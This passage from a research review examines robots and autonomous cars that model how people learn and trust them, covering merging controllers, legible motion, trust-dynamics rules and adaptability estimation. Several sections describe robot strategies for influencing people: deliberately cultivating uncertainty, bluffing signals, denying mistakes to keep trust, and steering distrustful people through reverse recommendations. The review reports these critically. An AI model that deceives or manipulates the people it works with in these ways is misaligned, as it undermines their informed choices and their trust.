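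The ratings don't show how much unpredictability itself harms trust. The trust version was easier to predict, but it was also designed to make drivers expect it to yield, so people may have liked it because it let them go first. Testing a car that always merged without yielding, in the same recognizable way, would have separated the two explanations.

The study also didn't include the earlier controllers that BAIT is meant to improve on. A Stackelberg car with an entropy reward had slowed simulated drivers about as much as BAIT's influence version, so the researchers used only the latter with real people. But the two cars might still feel quite different to drive beside. The study had no version that switched settings at random, so it isn't clear that the switching rule is what preserved some trust. Using the gentler setting for some merges might have been enough.

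The researchers also ran the switching version on a real car, a small electric Polaris GEM. It merged in front of a human driver over ten encounters, but this provides little evidence about trust.

### Simulated drivers who exploit certainty

In simulation, drivers made 22% less progress against the influence version than against the trust version. But the researchers had programmed these drivers to exploit a predictable car. A driver turned aggressive if the entropy of its belief stayed below 0.70 for six steps, and became more cautious if the entropy was above 0.75. The influence version keeps entropy high, so it was certain to do well against these drivers if its planner worked.

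Entropy is also low when a driver is sure that the car *won't* yield. When φ is below about 0.19, the simulated driver becomes aggressive towards a car that they are nearly certain won't yield. Some real drivers might do the same, but many would get out of its way, as they would for a tram.

In simulations, Mun and colleagues tested a version of BAIT that aimed to be both predictable and assertive, so that drivers would be sure it wouldn't yield. Drivers made about as much progress against it (1,963 units) as against the trust version (1,958), and more than against the influence version (1,534). The researchers conclude that influence depends on how predictable the robot is, not on whether drivers expect it to yield. But they programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive whenever they were certain what the robot would do, so the result mostly follows from that assumption.

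Some evidence supports the script. The drivers who learned to pass the Stackelberg car had met a car that was both assertive and easy to anticipate. But they could steer around it, and they lost only points if they crashed. It is unclear whether people would also resist a consistently assertive car when a collision would hurt them.

The accuracy figures for the particle filter have a similar problem. The researchers could check the filter against the true values for simulated drivers, but they had to reconstruct the values for real drivers. They looked for beliefs and strategies that explained the driving, but penalized strategies that differed from the one the model associates with each belief, and beliefs that differed from the filter's own moving average. A driver who ignored the car would still have received a reconstructed belief close to that average.

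By this measure, the filter was more accurate about real people's strategies than about simulated ones, with mean squared errors of 0.01 to 0.02 compared with 0.04 to 0.09. Real people are unlikely to be easier to read than simulated drivers, so the penalties in the reconstruction probably explain the difference.

Predicting where people will drive is a fairer test, since the researchers could check the predictions against recorded positions. The average error over five seconds was about 0.55 to 0.58 for people and 0.51 to 0.53 for simulated drivers, so the filter seems to predict the movements of both about equally well. However, the paper doesn't compare the filter with a simpler method that ignores beliefs.

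### Legible motion

Hiding a robot's intentions goes against more than a decade of research on making them clear. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) distinguish predictable motion, which an observer would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, from legible motion, which lets an observer work out the goal quickly.

They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, its predictability is exp(−C). After seeing part of a path, the observer compares how well it fits each possible goal. If the goals were equally likely and equally far away at the start, this comes to

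P(goal) ∝ exp(−cost of the best path from here to the goal)

A legible path is one that makes the probability of the true goal as high as possible along the way, especially near the beginning.

Suppose a robot hand can reach for one of two cups, 4 units ahead and 1 unit to the left or right. If it moves 2 units straight towards the right-hand cup, the observer gives that cup a 60% probability of being the goal. If it first moves to a point 1.6 units to the right and 1.2 units forward, the probability is 72%, but the whole path to the cup is 18% longer. The second motion is more legible but less predictable, because an observer who knew the goal would not expect the detour.

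So a robot can be less predictable in this sense and still be easier to understand. The drone and BAIT's influence version are hard to predict in another way, because they obscure what they are going to do. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that if the exaggerated detour was too large, observers became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015), 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to guess which one and fetch the matching ingredients. People worked more fluently with legible motion than with predictable motion, and both were better than motion planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything. Some people thought the robot was trying to deceive them when it moved in this last way. The researchers had chosen the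 least legible paths of this kind, so the comparison shows a bad case of unclear motion rather than a typical one.

Other studies have linked legible motion to trust, comfort and a feeling of safety, according to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025). In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) argue that a robot that moves unpredictably isn't trustworthy, even if it is safe. They think one unexplained lunge may outweigh many normal encounters, and that a robot should become more predictable as a situation becomes more uncertain. BAIT's influence version does the reverse by cultivating uncertainty only when the two cars are close and negotiating who goes first.

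Making a robot's abilities clear isn't always worth the time it takes. *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?* (Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey, 2023) considers a person and a robot building a tower together, where the person doesn't know whether the robot can reach the large blocks. A capable robot could show that it can, but this takes time, and the person may be slow to draw the right conclusion. If little time is left, the team can do better when the robot sticks to small blocks and reveals nothing. Across studies with 43 people, participants scored higher with the less informative robot in short interactions and rated the two robots about equally.

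Their argument applies to short interactions, where there is too little time for a lesson to be useful. The argument for the drone and BAIT applies to long ones, where people have time to learn how to exploit the robot. The two cases differ mainly in whether the person and the robot want the same thing.

In the tea task, anything people learned about the robot's goal helped both sides. In a contested merge, a driver who is sure the car will back off can take advantage of that. But even rival drivers both want to avoid a crash. A car could therefore have some reason to hide whether it will insist on going first, while making it as clear as possible that it won't hit anyone. The drone's entropy reward doesn't make this distinction, and the uncertainty it rewards is about collisions.

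### Firm but predictable

The best argument for keeping a car hard to predict is that people take advantage of one that always yields. In Cooper and colleagues' bridge game, people kept pushing in front of the timid car, and only 32% of those who met it described their own driving as fair. Drivers also gained an advantage over BAIT's trust version across 20 merges.

But the retaliating car in the same game discouraged this by following a rule for retaliating that people could learn, and the rule worked because they learned it. Of the people who met this car, 85% described its behaviour as fair, which wasn't significantly different from the 91% for the car that always backed off. They were also much more likely to describe their own driving as fair (73%).

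A real car couldn't block a road to show drivers that it will resist, and it would rarely meet the same driver again soon after. The ratings also concern fairness in a slow online game, not comfort at speed. Still, the experiment suggests that drivers exploit a car because it never resists, and that clear resistance may be enough to stop them. Nobody has compared such a car with BAIT or the one-step controller.

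In *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) note that critics could call deliberate unpredictability a form of strategic dishonesty. As a compromise, they propose a car that announces in advance how often it will use a signal, here a small nudge forward at an intersection, and then sticks to that policy.

Suppose the car intends to go first 30% of the time, and a driver is careful only when there is at least a 50% chance that the car will go first. If the car nudged forward only when it was about to go, the driver would be careful 30% of the time. The car can do better by also nudging forward three-sevenths of the times it means to wait. A nudge then means a 50% chance that the car will go, which is just enough to make the driver careful, so the driver is careful 60% of the time. The driver knows that half of the nudges are bluffs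 but still has good reason to be careful.

The model also includes trust, defined as the share of the signal's evidence that the driver accepts. In this example, no signal can persuade a driver whose trust is below 29%. At 50% trust, the car must bluff less to stay convincing, and the driver is careful only 43% of the time. Distrust therefore reduces the car's influence, whereas BAIT treats trust and influence as a trade-off.

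Peng and colleagues found in simulations that the method eliminated collisions and made drivers more careful. They haven't tested it on people, and they model a driver's trust as constant during an interaction. Real drivers might trust the nudge less each time it turned out to be a bluff, even if the car had announced how often it would bluff.

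## What a model of the learner has to capture

The robots described so far all plan around people who change, but their designers made very different assumptions about what changes and why. The table compares seven of these robots. The participant counts include people who worked only with a comparison robot.

| System | What the internal model holds | Learning rule | Where the rule comes from | What the robot observes | Timescale | What the robot optimizes | People tested |
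|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treadmill robot (Emken and colleagues) | Force expected on the next step | Correct part of each error, forget part of the old response | Fitted to each walker | Leg movement | A few steps | Fast adaptation, or small errors with little help | 10 with the assisting version |
| Table-clearing robot (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | Payoff of each pair of actions | Learn everything about one robot action, or nothing | Assumed, with a 0.9 chance of learning | Replies, or whether the person learned | 3 rounds | Objects in bins | 60 |
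| Trust-aware robot (Chen and colleagues) | Trust from 1 to 7 | Linear change after each outcome, plus noise | Fitted to ratings from 222 people | Whether the person steps in | 5 objects | Task reward | 201 online, 20 in person |
| Teaching arm (Tian and colleagues) | Four numbers for the arm's responsiveness and lag | Neural network | Fitted to commands from 12 people | Arm position, commands | About 3 minutes | Accurate internal model, little interference | 10 |
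| Full-model car (Sagheb and colleagues) | A strategy and a rule for changing it | Both change, at different speeds | Chosen by the designers | Both cars, driver's last action | 30 encounters per road | A slow driver, no collisions | 20 |
| One-step drone (Sagheb and colleagues) | Probabilities for what the drone wants | Bayesian-style update | Assumed | Person's position | 25 crossings | Fast crossing, no collisions, an unsure person | 11 |
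| BAIT (Mun and colleagues) | How far the driver expects the car to yield | Moving average, with a faster strategy on top | Assumed | Driver's actions, gap, closing speed | 20 merges | Influence or trust, within a limit on risk | 30 |

None of these rules covers everything that mattered in the experiments. A fuller rule would represent how widely people generalize a lesson, the different speeds at which their beliefs change, forgetting, evidence too weak to notice, how sure people are, how they differ from one another, and how they explain the robot's behavior to themselves. Trust is a good place to start because people can rate it after every event, and researchers can check a rule against those ratings.

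### Trust as a changing number

Chen and colleagues' learning rule for trust is

new trust ~ N(α_e · old trust + β_e, σ_e)

where N is a bell curve with the given mean and spread, and e is what just happened, such as the robot lifting a bottle or the person taking the glass. Each outcome has its own α, β and σ. Engineers call a rule of this kind linear-Gaussian. When α is below 1, a success adds less to trust that is already high, and a failure costs more, which is the pattern in the fitted data.

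Trust affects behaviour through the person's confidence b that the robot will succeed with a particular object. The probability that the person lets the robot try is

S(b · reward for success + (1 − b) · reward for failure)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Success and failure are worth 1 and 0 for a bottle, 2 and −4 for the can, and 3 and −9 for the wine glass. This gives the following probabilities of letting the robot try:

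| Confidence in the robot | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 27% | 5% |
| 75% | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 71% | 80% | 86% |

A person who doubts the robot will usually let it take a bottle but almost never the glass, so the robot starts with the bottles.

The rule's only record of the past is the current level of trust. In the experiments, a success raised trust more when it came early. The rule predicts some of this, because trust starts low and has more room to rise. But Chen and colleagues also point to the primacy effect, a bias towards crediting people more for early successes. The rule can't represent that, since it treats a first success and a fifth alike if trust is at the same level.

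### How far a lesson carries

A single trust score assumes that every lesson is about the whole robot, while the table-clearing rule assumes the opposite. The rule's rival failed because people didn't generalize as it predicted. Soh and colleagues found a pattern between these extremes, in which trust carried over more to tasks of the same kind. After people watched a household robot do a task, their trust in it for other tasks of that kind differed from their trust in it for the watched task by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.78 points for tasks of another kind.

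They therefore replaced the single score with a function that gives a level of trust for each task. The function estimates how similar two tasks are from short descriptions in words, and it predicted trust better than earlier models did, both for new tasks and for new people. None of the seven robots uses a rule like this. The teaching arm comes closest. In its model, an operator who learns about the lag at one target will expect it at the others, but this follows from the arm's equations, not from data on how people generalize.

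What people learn about one robot may also carry over to another. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to deliver medicines around a simulated hospital, either by letting robots drive themselves or by steering them by hand. Each delivery used a robot with a different name, but the model has one level of trust for the whole fleet, so when one robot fails, modeled trust in all of them falls equally.

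Research on how people learn concepts suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as the number. *How to help humans understand robots* (Zewe, 2022) describes how Booth, Sharma and colleagues drew on two theories to review 35 papers on people teaching robots. According to analogical transfer theory, people understand a new thing by comparing it with something familiar, so a robot arm that looks human but moves differently will mislead them. According to variation theory, people need to see what stays the same and what changes across different examples, including failures, but experimenters often show the same task repeatedly and rarely show mistakes.

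The far bottle shows why variety helps. When the arm fails to lift it, a person could conclude that the arm can't lift bottles, can't lift full ones, can't lift anything that far away, or can't lift a full one that far away. Repeating the failure doesn't show which explanation is right. If the arm then lifts a full bottle nearby and an empty one from the far position, only the last explanation is left. A planner that models people as learning about one action at a time would assign no value to these two demonstrations, since under that model neither teaches anything about the failed action. Booth and her colleagues had not yet tested their recommendations when Zewe wrote, so the argument rests on what psychologists know about learning in general.

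### Changes over seconds and weeks

Two-rate adaptation is one reason to think a model of the learner needs more than one learning speed. The full-model car and BAIT both have a slow variable and a fast one.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, found that letting modeled trust change at two speeds instead of one made little difference to the predictions. In their study, 51 people supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors and reported each rise or fall in their trust. The researchers compared a rule that uses only the current level of trust with one that also uses the level before it, which allows for a second speed. The two rules made similar predictions for every participant, because the second rule's extra component faded almost completely in a single time step. But the two sessions were only 30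 seconds apart, so the study couldn't detect changes that take days.

Studies that last for weeks do find changes in how people see a robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), six blind people used a navigation robot over three weeks. They became much more willing to let it ask others to move or to help (p < 0.002 for both), and they rated its descriptions of their surroundings as easier to understand. Their general ratings of it as a social being showed no clear trend, so a robot that tracked only a general impression would have missed what they were learning. Most grew more confident, but one stayed the same and one lost confidence in the third week.

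Other long-term measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern chatbots, so they apply to robots only by analogy. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they got to know a new one over four weeks. At first they carried over their ideas about the old companion to the new one. By the second week, their ratings of the two had moved significantly further apart on 16 of 22 measures. A learning rule fitted only to the first day would therefore describe people's beliefs about the old companion as much as their beliefs about the new one.

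In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, whichever version they used. Familiarity alone may have caused some of that rise, and none of the seven learning rules includes it.

### Forgetting

The treadmill rule is the only one in which people lose part of what they have learned without seeing anything new. The moving average in BAIT drops old evidence only as new evidence replaces it, so a driver who was away for a month would return with the same expectations. The studies gave people little chance to forget. In the one with 20 drivers, each encounter started as soon as the previous one ended.

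Forgetting is also hard to measure from behaviour. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model, when people steered a delivery by hand, and so didn't see how the robot performed on its own, high trust became low trust 86% of the time. This may overstate how fast people forget, because the model infers trust from whether people send the robot, so anyone who steers several deliveries in a row will appear to distrust it. Chen and colleagues asked people directly about their trust, which stayed about the same or fell slightly when people took an object themselves.

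Better evidence comes from the drivers who forgot limits of their cruise control that they had read about but never encountered. This suggests that the rate of forgetting should depend on how someone learned a fact and whether it has come up since, which a single rate like the treadmill's can't capture.

### Evidence too weak to notice

Tian and colleagues' simulated threshold learner ignored small surprises, but nobody has checked whether the 12 real operators did the same. BAIT also uses a simple threshold, a 25-metre limit on evidence from the car's behaviour, though the researchers chose the distance themselves.

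A coarse measurement can also make gradual learning look like it has a threshold. Williams and colleagues recorded trust in steps of five percentage points, so smaller changes could go unrecorded until they added up. To tell a real threshold from slow learning, an experimenter could show one group a few large errors and another group many small ones. Gradual learners would eventually learn from the small errors, but people with a threshold would not.

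### How sure the person is

Two people can expect the same thing of a robot and still learn from its behavior at different rates. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), most people's trust changed with the robot's performance and then settled over repeated interactions. The paper's model produces this pattern by keeping running totals of the robot's successes and failures and predicting trust from the share of successes.

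Suppose one driver has seen a car yield once and insist on going first once, and another has seen it do each 50 times. Both expect it to yield half the time. If it yields at the next merge, the first driver's expectation rises to 67% and the second's to 50.5%. BAIT would represent both drivers' beliefs as 0.5 and, after an observation that fully suggested yielding, move both to 0.625. It would also assign both beliefs the maximum entropy, although the second driver knows the car well.

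The drone does better in this respect because it keeps a probability for each aim the person might attribute to it. The teaching arm uses only a best guess of the operator's beliefs, so it can't distinguish a mistaken belief the operator holds firmly from one held tentatively.

### Differences between people

The treadmill researchers fitted a rule to each walker. The other six systems use one rule for everyone, though some also infer a person's current state as they go. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) shows that a single rule can fail to fit many people. Of 130 people, 91 changed their trust roughly as the Bayesian model predicts. Another 25 hardly trusted the robot at all, and the trust of the other 14 rose and fell unpredictably. All three types appeared however reliable the robot was. A robot that picks up bottles to earn trust may not succeed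 with someone of the second type.

Williams and colleagues also found three groups, but they grouped people by whether trust responded differently to good and bad performance. About 59% responded similarly to both, 33% lost trust more quickly than they gained it, and 8% did the opposite. In the rule fitted to the second group, better performance slightly lowers trust, which suggests that these people were judging something other than what the researchers measured as performance.

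For two of the groups, the worst prediction error was smaller with the group's rule than with rules fitted to individuals. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently in the second session, so that a rule fitted closely to one person's first session no longer suited that person. But if each group's rule was scored only on its own members, the comparison may make the group rules look better than they are, because the smallest group had about four chances to produce a large error, while the individual rules had about fifty.

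### Why the person thinks the robot did it

The same failure can teach different lessons depending on how the person explains it. After each failed delivery, Mangalindan and colleagues showed people one of four kinds of message. From the choices of 16 people over 60 deliveries each, they estimated how trust changed next:

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
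|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, with the remedy | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial | 88% | 0% |

These estimates are rough. The robots failed a quarter of the time, so even if people had sent them on every delivery, there would have been only about 60 failures per message. Still, a learning rule that includes only success and failure cannot represent any such effect.

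A planner that used these numbers to maximize trust would deny its mistakes to people who trusted it and give long explanations to those who didn't. The researchers advise against denial unless it is true. More trust also wasn't good for the participants' scores. A successful delivery earned 50 points and a failure lost 100, so sending a robot earned 12.5 points on average. Steering it by hand earned 30, so sending it would have scored higher only if it had succeeded at least 87% of the time.

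None of the seven robots allows for a person realizing that the robot is trying to influence them. Tian and colleagues assume that the operator ignores the robot's pushes, and Chen and colleagues assume that people don't expect deliberate deception. The drone's model includes a person's guesses about the drone's aims, but it leaves out the possibility that the person guesses the drone is trying to keep them uncertain.

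Suspicion could change how people act as well as how they learn. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes two models of people with low trust, one in which they ignore the robot's advice and one in which they do the opposite. If they do the opposite, a robot could steer them towards one action by recommending the other, which would give it a reason to keep their trust low. The review reports that planning with these models can produce manipulative behaviour that harms the relationship in the long run.

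### When a crude rule is enough

Each addition to a learning rule requires more data. Chen and colleagues distinguish nine outcomes, because there are three kinds of object and, for each kind, the robot can lift it, the robot can drop it, or the person can take it. They had to fit three coefficients for each outcome and one number for the noise in the ratings, 28 numbers in all, to about 1,100 changes in trust. If the effect of each outcome also depended on the previous outcome, they would have had to fit over 200 numbers, with about five changes in trust for each.

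Fitting a rule to one person is harder still. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) used a person's first 20 ratings to fit four numbers, then revised them after every five ratings. A robot that clears five objects from each table would have to clear four tables to collect 20 ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that assigning a new person to a known group could be quicker, but they haven't yet tested how soon a robot could do it.

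More data of the same kind doesn't always help, because different beliefs and preferences can produce identical commands. Mun and colleagues acknowledge that a driver's actions alone can't uniquely reveal the driver's belief and strategy. When collecting data for their model, Chen and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by asking people to rate their trust. Their robot then inferred trust from people's actions, without ratings. This seems a sensible compromise, because frequent questions can disrupt the task.

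Planning also requires more computation. If the three bottles are interchangeable, Chen and colleagues' table can be in 16 states, which gives 112 combinations with seven levels of trust. Tracking trust separately for bottles, cans and glasses would raise that to 5,488.

A designer can do without this detail if every plausible rule leads to the same action. When the robot always succeeds, almost any rule in which success builds trust leads it to start with the bottles and leave the glass until last, since waiting has almost no downside. The robot that reaches for the far bottle also needs to know whether the chance of learning from a failure is above or below 0.63. The robot that drops bottles on purpose needs to know much more: how much the person trusts it now, how far each failure will lower that trust, and whether the person will guess that the failures are deliberate.

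## When people learn faster, slower or by another rule

A robot that plans around people's learning may have the right learning rule but the wrong number in it. The table-clearing robot assumed that 90% of people would learn from its failure, but only 73% did. People may also follow a different rule, like the drivers who no longer responded to an autonomous car the way its planner predicted. A wrong number is easier to correct, because the robot can estimate it while interacting with people. But a wrong rule can look like a wrong number, and a robot that adjusts only the number may then keep trying harder to influence people without any effect.

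### One plan, five operators

As in the earlier one-number example, the true lag is 1, the operator starts out believing it is 0, and the robot plans for a learner who closes 20% of the gap after each observation. The robot shows a lag of 2 three times and then the true lag. The table gives five operators' beliefs after the three exaggerated observations and, for comparison, after three true ones.

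| Operator | After three lags of 2 | After three lags of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closes 20% of the gap, as assumed | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Closes 40% | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Closes 10% | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Closes 20% but ignores gaps below 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Closes 20% but discounts the exaggeration | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The fast learner would have done better without teaching. Once the robot stops exaggerating, this operator pushes too hard against the drift and the arm veers to the other side. With the slow learner, the arm still drifts in the original direction, but less than it would have without teaching. Underestimating the learning rate therefore does more harm here than overestimating it. To be more cautious, the robot could exaggerate once and then show the truth twice, which would bring the fast, average and slow learners to 0.93, 0.62 and 0.35. All three would be closer to the truth than with no teaching,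 and none would overshoot.

The operator who ignores small gaps learns as planned from the exaggerated lags, because those gaps are large. If they see only the true lag, their belief stalls at 0.74, as the threshold learner's did in the earlier teaching example. A single lag of about 2.05 would then correct it, because the gap is well above the threshold and closing 20% of it brings the belief to the true value.

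The last operator realizes that the robot is adding to the drift and learns only from the arm's own drift, so the exaggeration doesn't help them learn. They may still correct for the added drift while it lasts. If so, their correction will shrink as soon as the robot removes the added drift, whereas a slow learner's would not. The robot should stop exaggerating for this operator or explain what it is doing.

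### What one trial reveals

Suppose the robot can read the operator's belief exactly from the size of their push. After the first lag of 2 it expects a belief of 0.4 and finds 0.8. The operator has closed 40% of the gap, so the rate is 0.4. The robot now needs the lag y for which

0.8 + 0.4 × (y − 0.8) = 1

and the answer is 1.3. Showing that lag takes the operator to the truth in two observations, one fewer than the original plan allowed.

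The same calculation for the slow learner gives a second lag of 8.2, which is unreasonably large for a robot to show. If the robot can't show a lag above 2, it needs six lags of 2, which bring the belief to 0.94, and a seventh of about 1.6. That is still much quicker than practice with the true lag, which would take 27 observations to reach 0.94.

Real pushes vary, though. If each push differs from the belief by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate estimated after a lag of 2 has an error of 0.1. A push of 0.8 is then compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 0.6. If the push came from an average learner, showing 1.3 next would bring them only to 0.58, whereas the original plan would have brought them to 0.72.

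The robot should therefore combine the evidence from the push with what it knows about people in general. If learning rates vary around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot should weight the two sources equally, which gives a best estimate of 0.3. It would then show a lag of about 1.93, which would take the fast learner to 1.25 and the average one to 0.71. Both miss the target, but the robot can adjust again after the next push.

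Waiting for more data also has a drawback. After three lags of 2, the error in the fast learner's estimated rate falls to about 0.05, but by then their belief is at 1.57. Exaggeration does at least make the first estimate more accurate, since a lag of 2 gives half the error of a lag of 1.

The robot can also check the rule itself by dividing each change in belief by the gap that caused it. For a learner with a constant rate, this ratio is the same every time. For the operator who discounts the exaggeration, it is 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three lags of 2, then jumps to 0.20 when the robot shows the truth. A rate that depends on what the robot shows suggests that the rule is wrong. But with as much noise as in the example above, the robot would need many trials to notice even that jump.

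### Adaptability as a hidden state

The main remedy tested with people is to treat the learning rate as part of the hidden state. In a 2017 shared-autonomy study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot rates one bottle as the better choice, and it estimates how willing the person is to change their mind as they work together. This goes further than Mun and colleagues' BAIT, which tracks each driver's belief but fixes the learning rate in advance.

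This robot uses a bounded-memory adaptation model, which starts from a list of ways to do the task, called modes. This task has two, one for each bottle. If the robot is following a different mode from the person, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. This α resembles the one in the table-clearing task, but it measures willingness to go along with a plan rather than the chance of learning a fact.

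"Bounded memory" means that people judge what the robot is doing from its last k actions only. The researchers set k to 1, because most people who changed their minds did so in reaction to the robot's previous move. Since a person has to guess the robot's mode from its motion, the probability that they switch at a given step is

α × P(robot is heading for the other bottle, given its last move)

With an α of 0.5, a move straight ahead that suits both bottles equally gives a 25% chance of a switch. A move that clearly favours the other bottle raises the chance to almost 50%.

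The person can only request a movement with the joystick, and the robot alone decides how the arm moves. A robot rewarded only for the task would ignore the person, so the researchers added a penalty for disagreeing. The robot earns 11 for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and loses 0.32 for each step on which it openly follows a different mode from the person. It loses 0.96 over three such steps and 1.28 over four. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, the extra 1 point for the better bottle therefore makes up for at most three steps of open disagreement.

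The next table shows how quickly the robot's belief about α can change if the robot starts with equal probabilities for five values and each disagreement is unmistakable.

| What the person does | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Insists once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Insists twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
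| Switches at once | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The robot also has to infer from a noisy joystick which bottle the person wants. It therefore tracks ten combinations of adaptability and mode in each of 52 visible states, or 520 states. The researchers solved this MOMDP with SARSOP, an approximate method that, unlike QMDP, gives the robot a reason to gather information. In an overview of the work by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot first moves its arm straight ahead, which commits it to neither bottle, and waits to see whether the person follows or keeps pushing to the side.

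### Fifty-one people and two bottles

Each participant first chose a bottle, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice. Participants did the task three times with one of three robots. The first estimated their adaptability, α, while a compliant robot always helped them reach the bottle they wanted and a stubborn robot always went to the better bottle. The compliant robot used the same model as the first, but with α fixed at 0 and both bottles worth the same. Fixing α at 1 would produce the stubborn robot. The study therefore compares estimating α with the two most extreme wrong guesses about it.

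Of the 16 people with the estimating robot, 12 went to the better bottle at least once and nine did so in the last trial. Of the 17 with the compliant robot, 15 stuck to their own choice throughout. Teams earned significantly more with the estimating robot than with the compliant one (p = 0.001). Teams with the stubborn robot necessarily earned the most, but people trusted it less than the estimating robot (p = 0.010). Trust in the estimating robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, not significantly different from trust in the compliant one.

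The comparison with the stubborn robot isn't quite fair because the researchers warned participants in the other two groups that the robot might not follow their inputs, but don't mention warning this group. Surprise may explain some of this group's lower trust. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016), which reports an earlier experiment, also found that people trusted a robot with this kind of model more than one that ignored their adaptability, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). The shared-autonomy study also didn't include a robot that assumed everyone had average adaptability, so it can't show how much estimating each person's adaptability improves on that assumption.

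Three of the 12 people who had followed the robot had gone back to their own bottle by the last trial. This could be chance, if people start each trial afresh. They could also have been losing patience, which the model can't represent because α stays fixed throughout the task.

The robot would misjudge people more if they followed other rules. If someone always gives way at the third disagreement, the robot puts their average adaptability at 0.17 after two refusals and may well comply just before they would have given way. Someone who resists *because* the robot is pushing, like the participant who avoided the bin of sweets that a robot arm seemed to favour, would look like a person with an α of 0. The robot would then do as they wished, which is a good outcome even though its model of them is wrong. So the method is designed to handle a wrong estimate of α, and it copes with some people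 who follow a different rule only because its fallback is to comply.

### A robot that can speak

In the bottle study, the robot could influence people only by moving. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) added speech to the same model. Online participants chose which way to rotate a table they were carrying out of a room with a robot. The better direction left the robot facing the door, but the researchers had made the other direction look shorter.

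They first measured adaptability in a separate group, as the number of times a person switched to the robot's direction divided by the number of disagreements. They used the distribution of these scores as the robot's starting belief, instead of treating every level of adaptability as equally likely. Scores calculated this way tend to be too high. In a single run, someone whose true adaptability is 0.5 has a 50% chance of switching after one disagreement, which gives a score of 1, and a 25% chance of switching after two, which gives a score of 0.5. The average over all possible outcomes is 0.69.

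The model also has a separate number for how readily people obey a spoken command. A third addition lets α change when the robot says that it thinks it knows the best way. To measure this change, the researchers estimated people's adaptability before and after the robot said this. Those who started at 0.5 or above became very adaptable, while some of the least adaptable didn't change.

In the main experiment, with 151 people, 60% adapted to a robot that never spoke and 79% to one that could say it thought it knew best, but the difference wasn't significant. Everyone whose robot could give a command, such as suggesting that they rotate the table clockwise, adapted. People trusted the commanding robot and the silent one equally, but the researchers couldn't show the same for the robot that claimed to know best, and several people doubted its claim. In a follow-up with 52 people, that robot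 dropped the words "I think" and 90% adapted, not significantly more than the 79% in the main experiment.

Letting α vary makes the model more flexible, but the robot still relies on a table of changes that the researchers measured beforehand. The 100% figure suggests that in an easy task where people have little at stake, a robot that can make a plain request may not need to estimate anyone's adaptability.

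### Expecting too little of people

Whether a high or a low guess does more damage depends on the task. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) varies both errors in a simulated intersection, where an autonomous car tries to get a driver to let it go first. The driver is either a leader, who expects to go first, or a follower, who yields. As the cars approach, the driver works out which role the autonomous car has taken and, with some probability, switches to the opposite role. The autonomous car plans with an estimate of that probability, and the estimate may be wrong.

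The table covers drivers who began as leaders, with 1,000 simulated runs for each row.

| Driver's true probability of switching | Car's estimate | Runs in which the car went first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |

Overestimating people hinders the car very little, presumably because a driver has several chances to switch. A driver with a 30% probability of switching at each chance has an 83% probability of having switched after five. Even a slight underestimate, however, ends the attempt. The car may choose only plans with a predicted collision risk of at most 2%. If it estimates a 2% chance that the driver won't switch, the plan just passes, but at 5% it doesn't. He and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to this safety limit.

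No run ended in a collision, but the simulated drivers all followed the rule that the car assumed, so these results only test the effect of a wrong number in that rule. A real driver who never switches would be a harder test for a car that is certain they will. In the table-clearing task, the opposite error did the harm, because a robot that expects too much of people fails in front of them without any benefit.

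A low estimate is also hard to correct. This car doesn't revise its estimate, but even a car that did would learn nothing from encounters in which it held back. It would have to try going first occasionally, when it was safe, to discover that drivers were more willing than it assumed.

### Noticing that nothing fits

Ordinary Bayesian updating divides all the probability among the candidates on the robot's list, so one candidate can reach 95% even when they all predict badly. The cooking robot from the first section avoids this problem by inferring a switch only when no known recipe fits.

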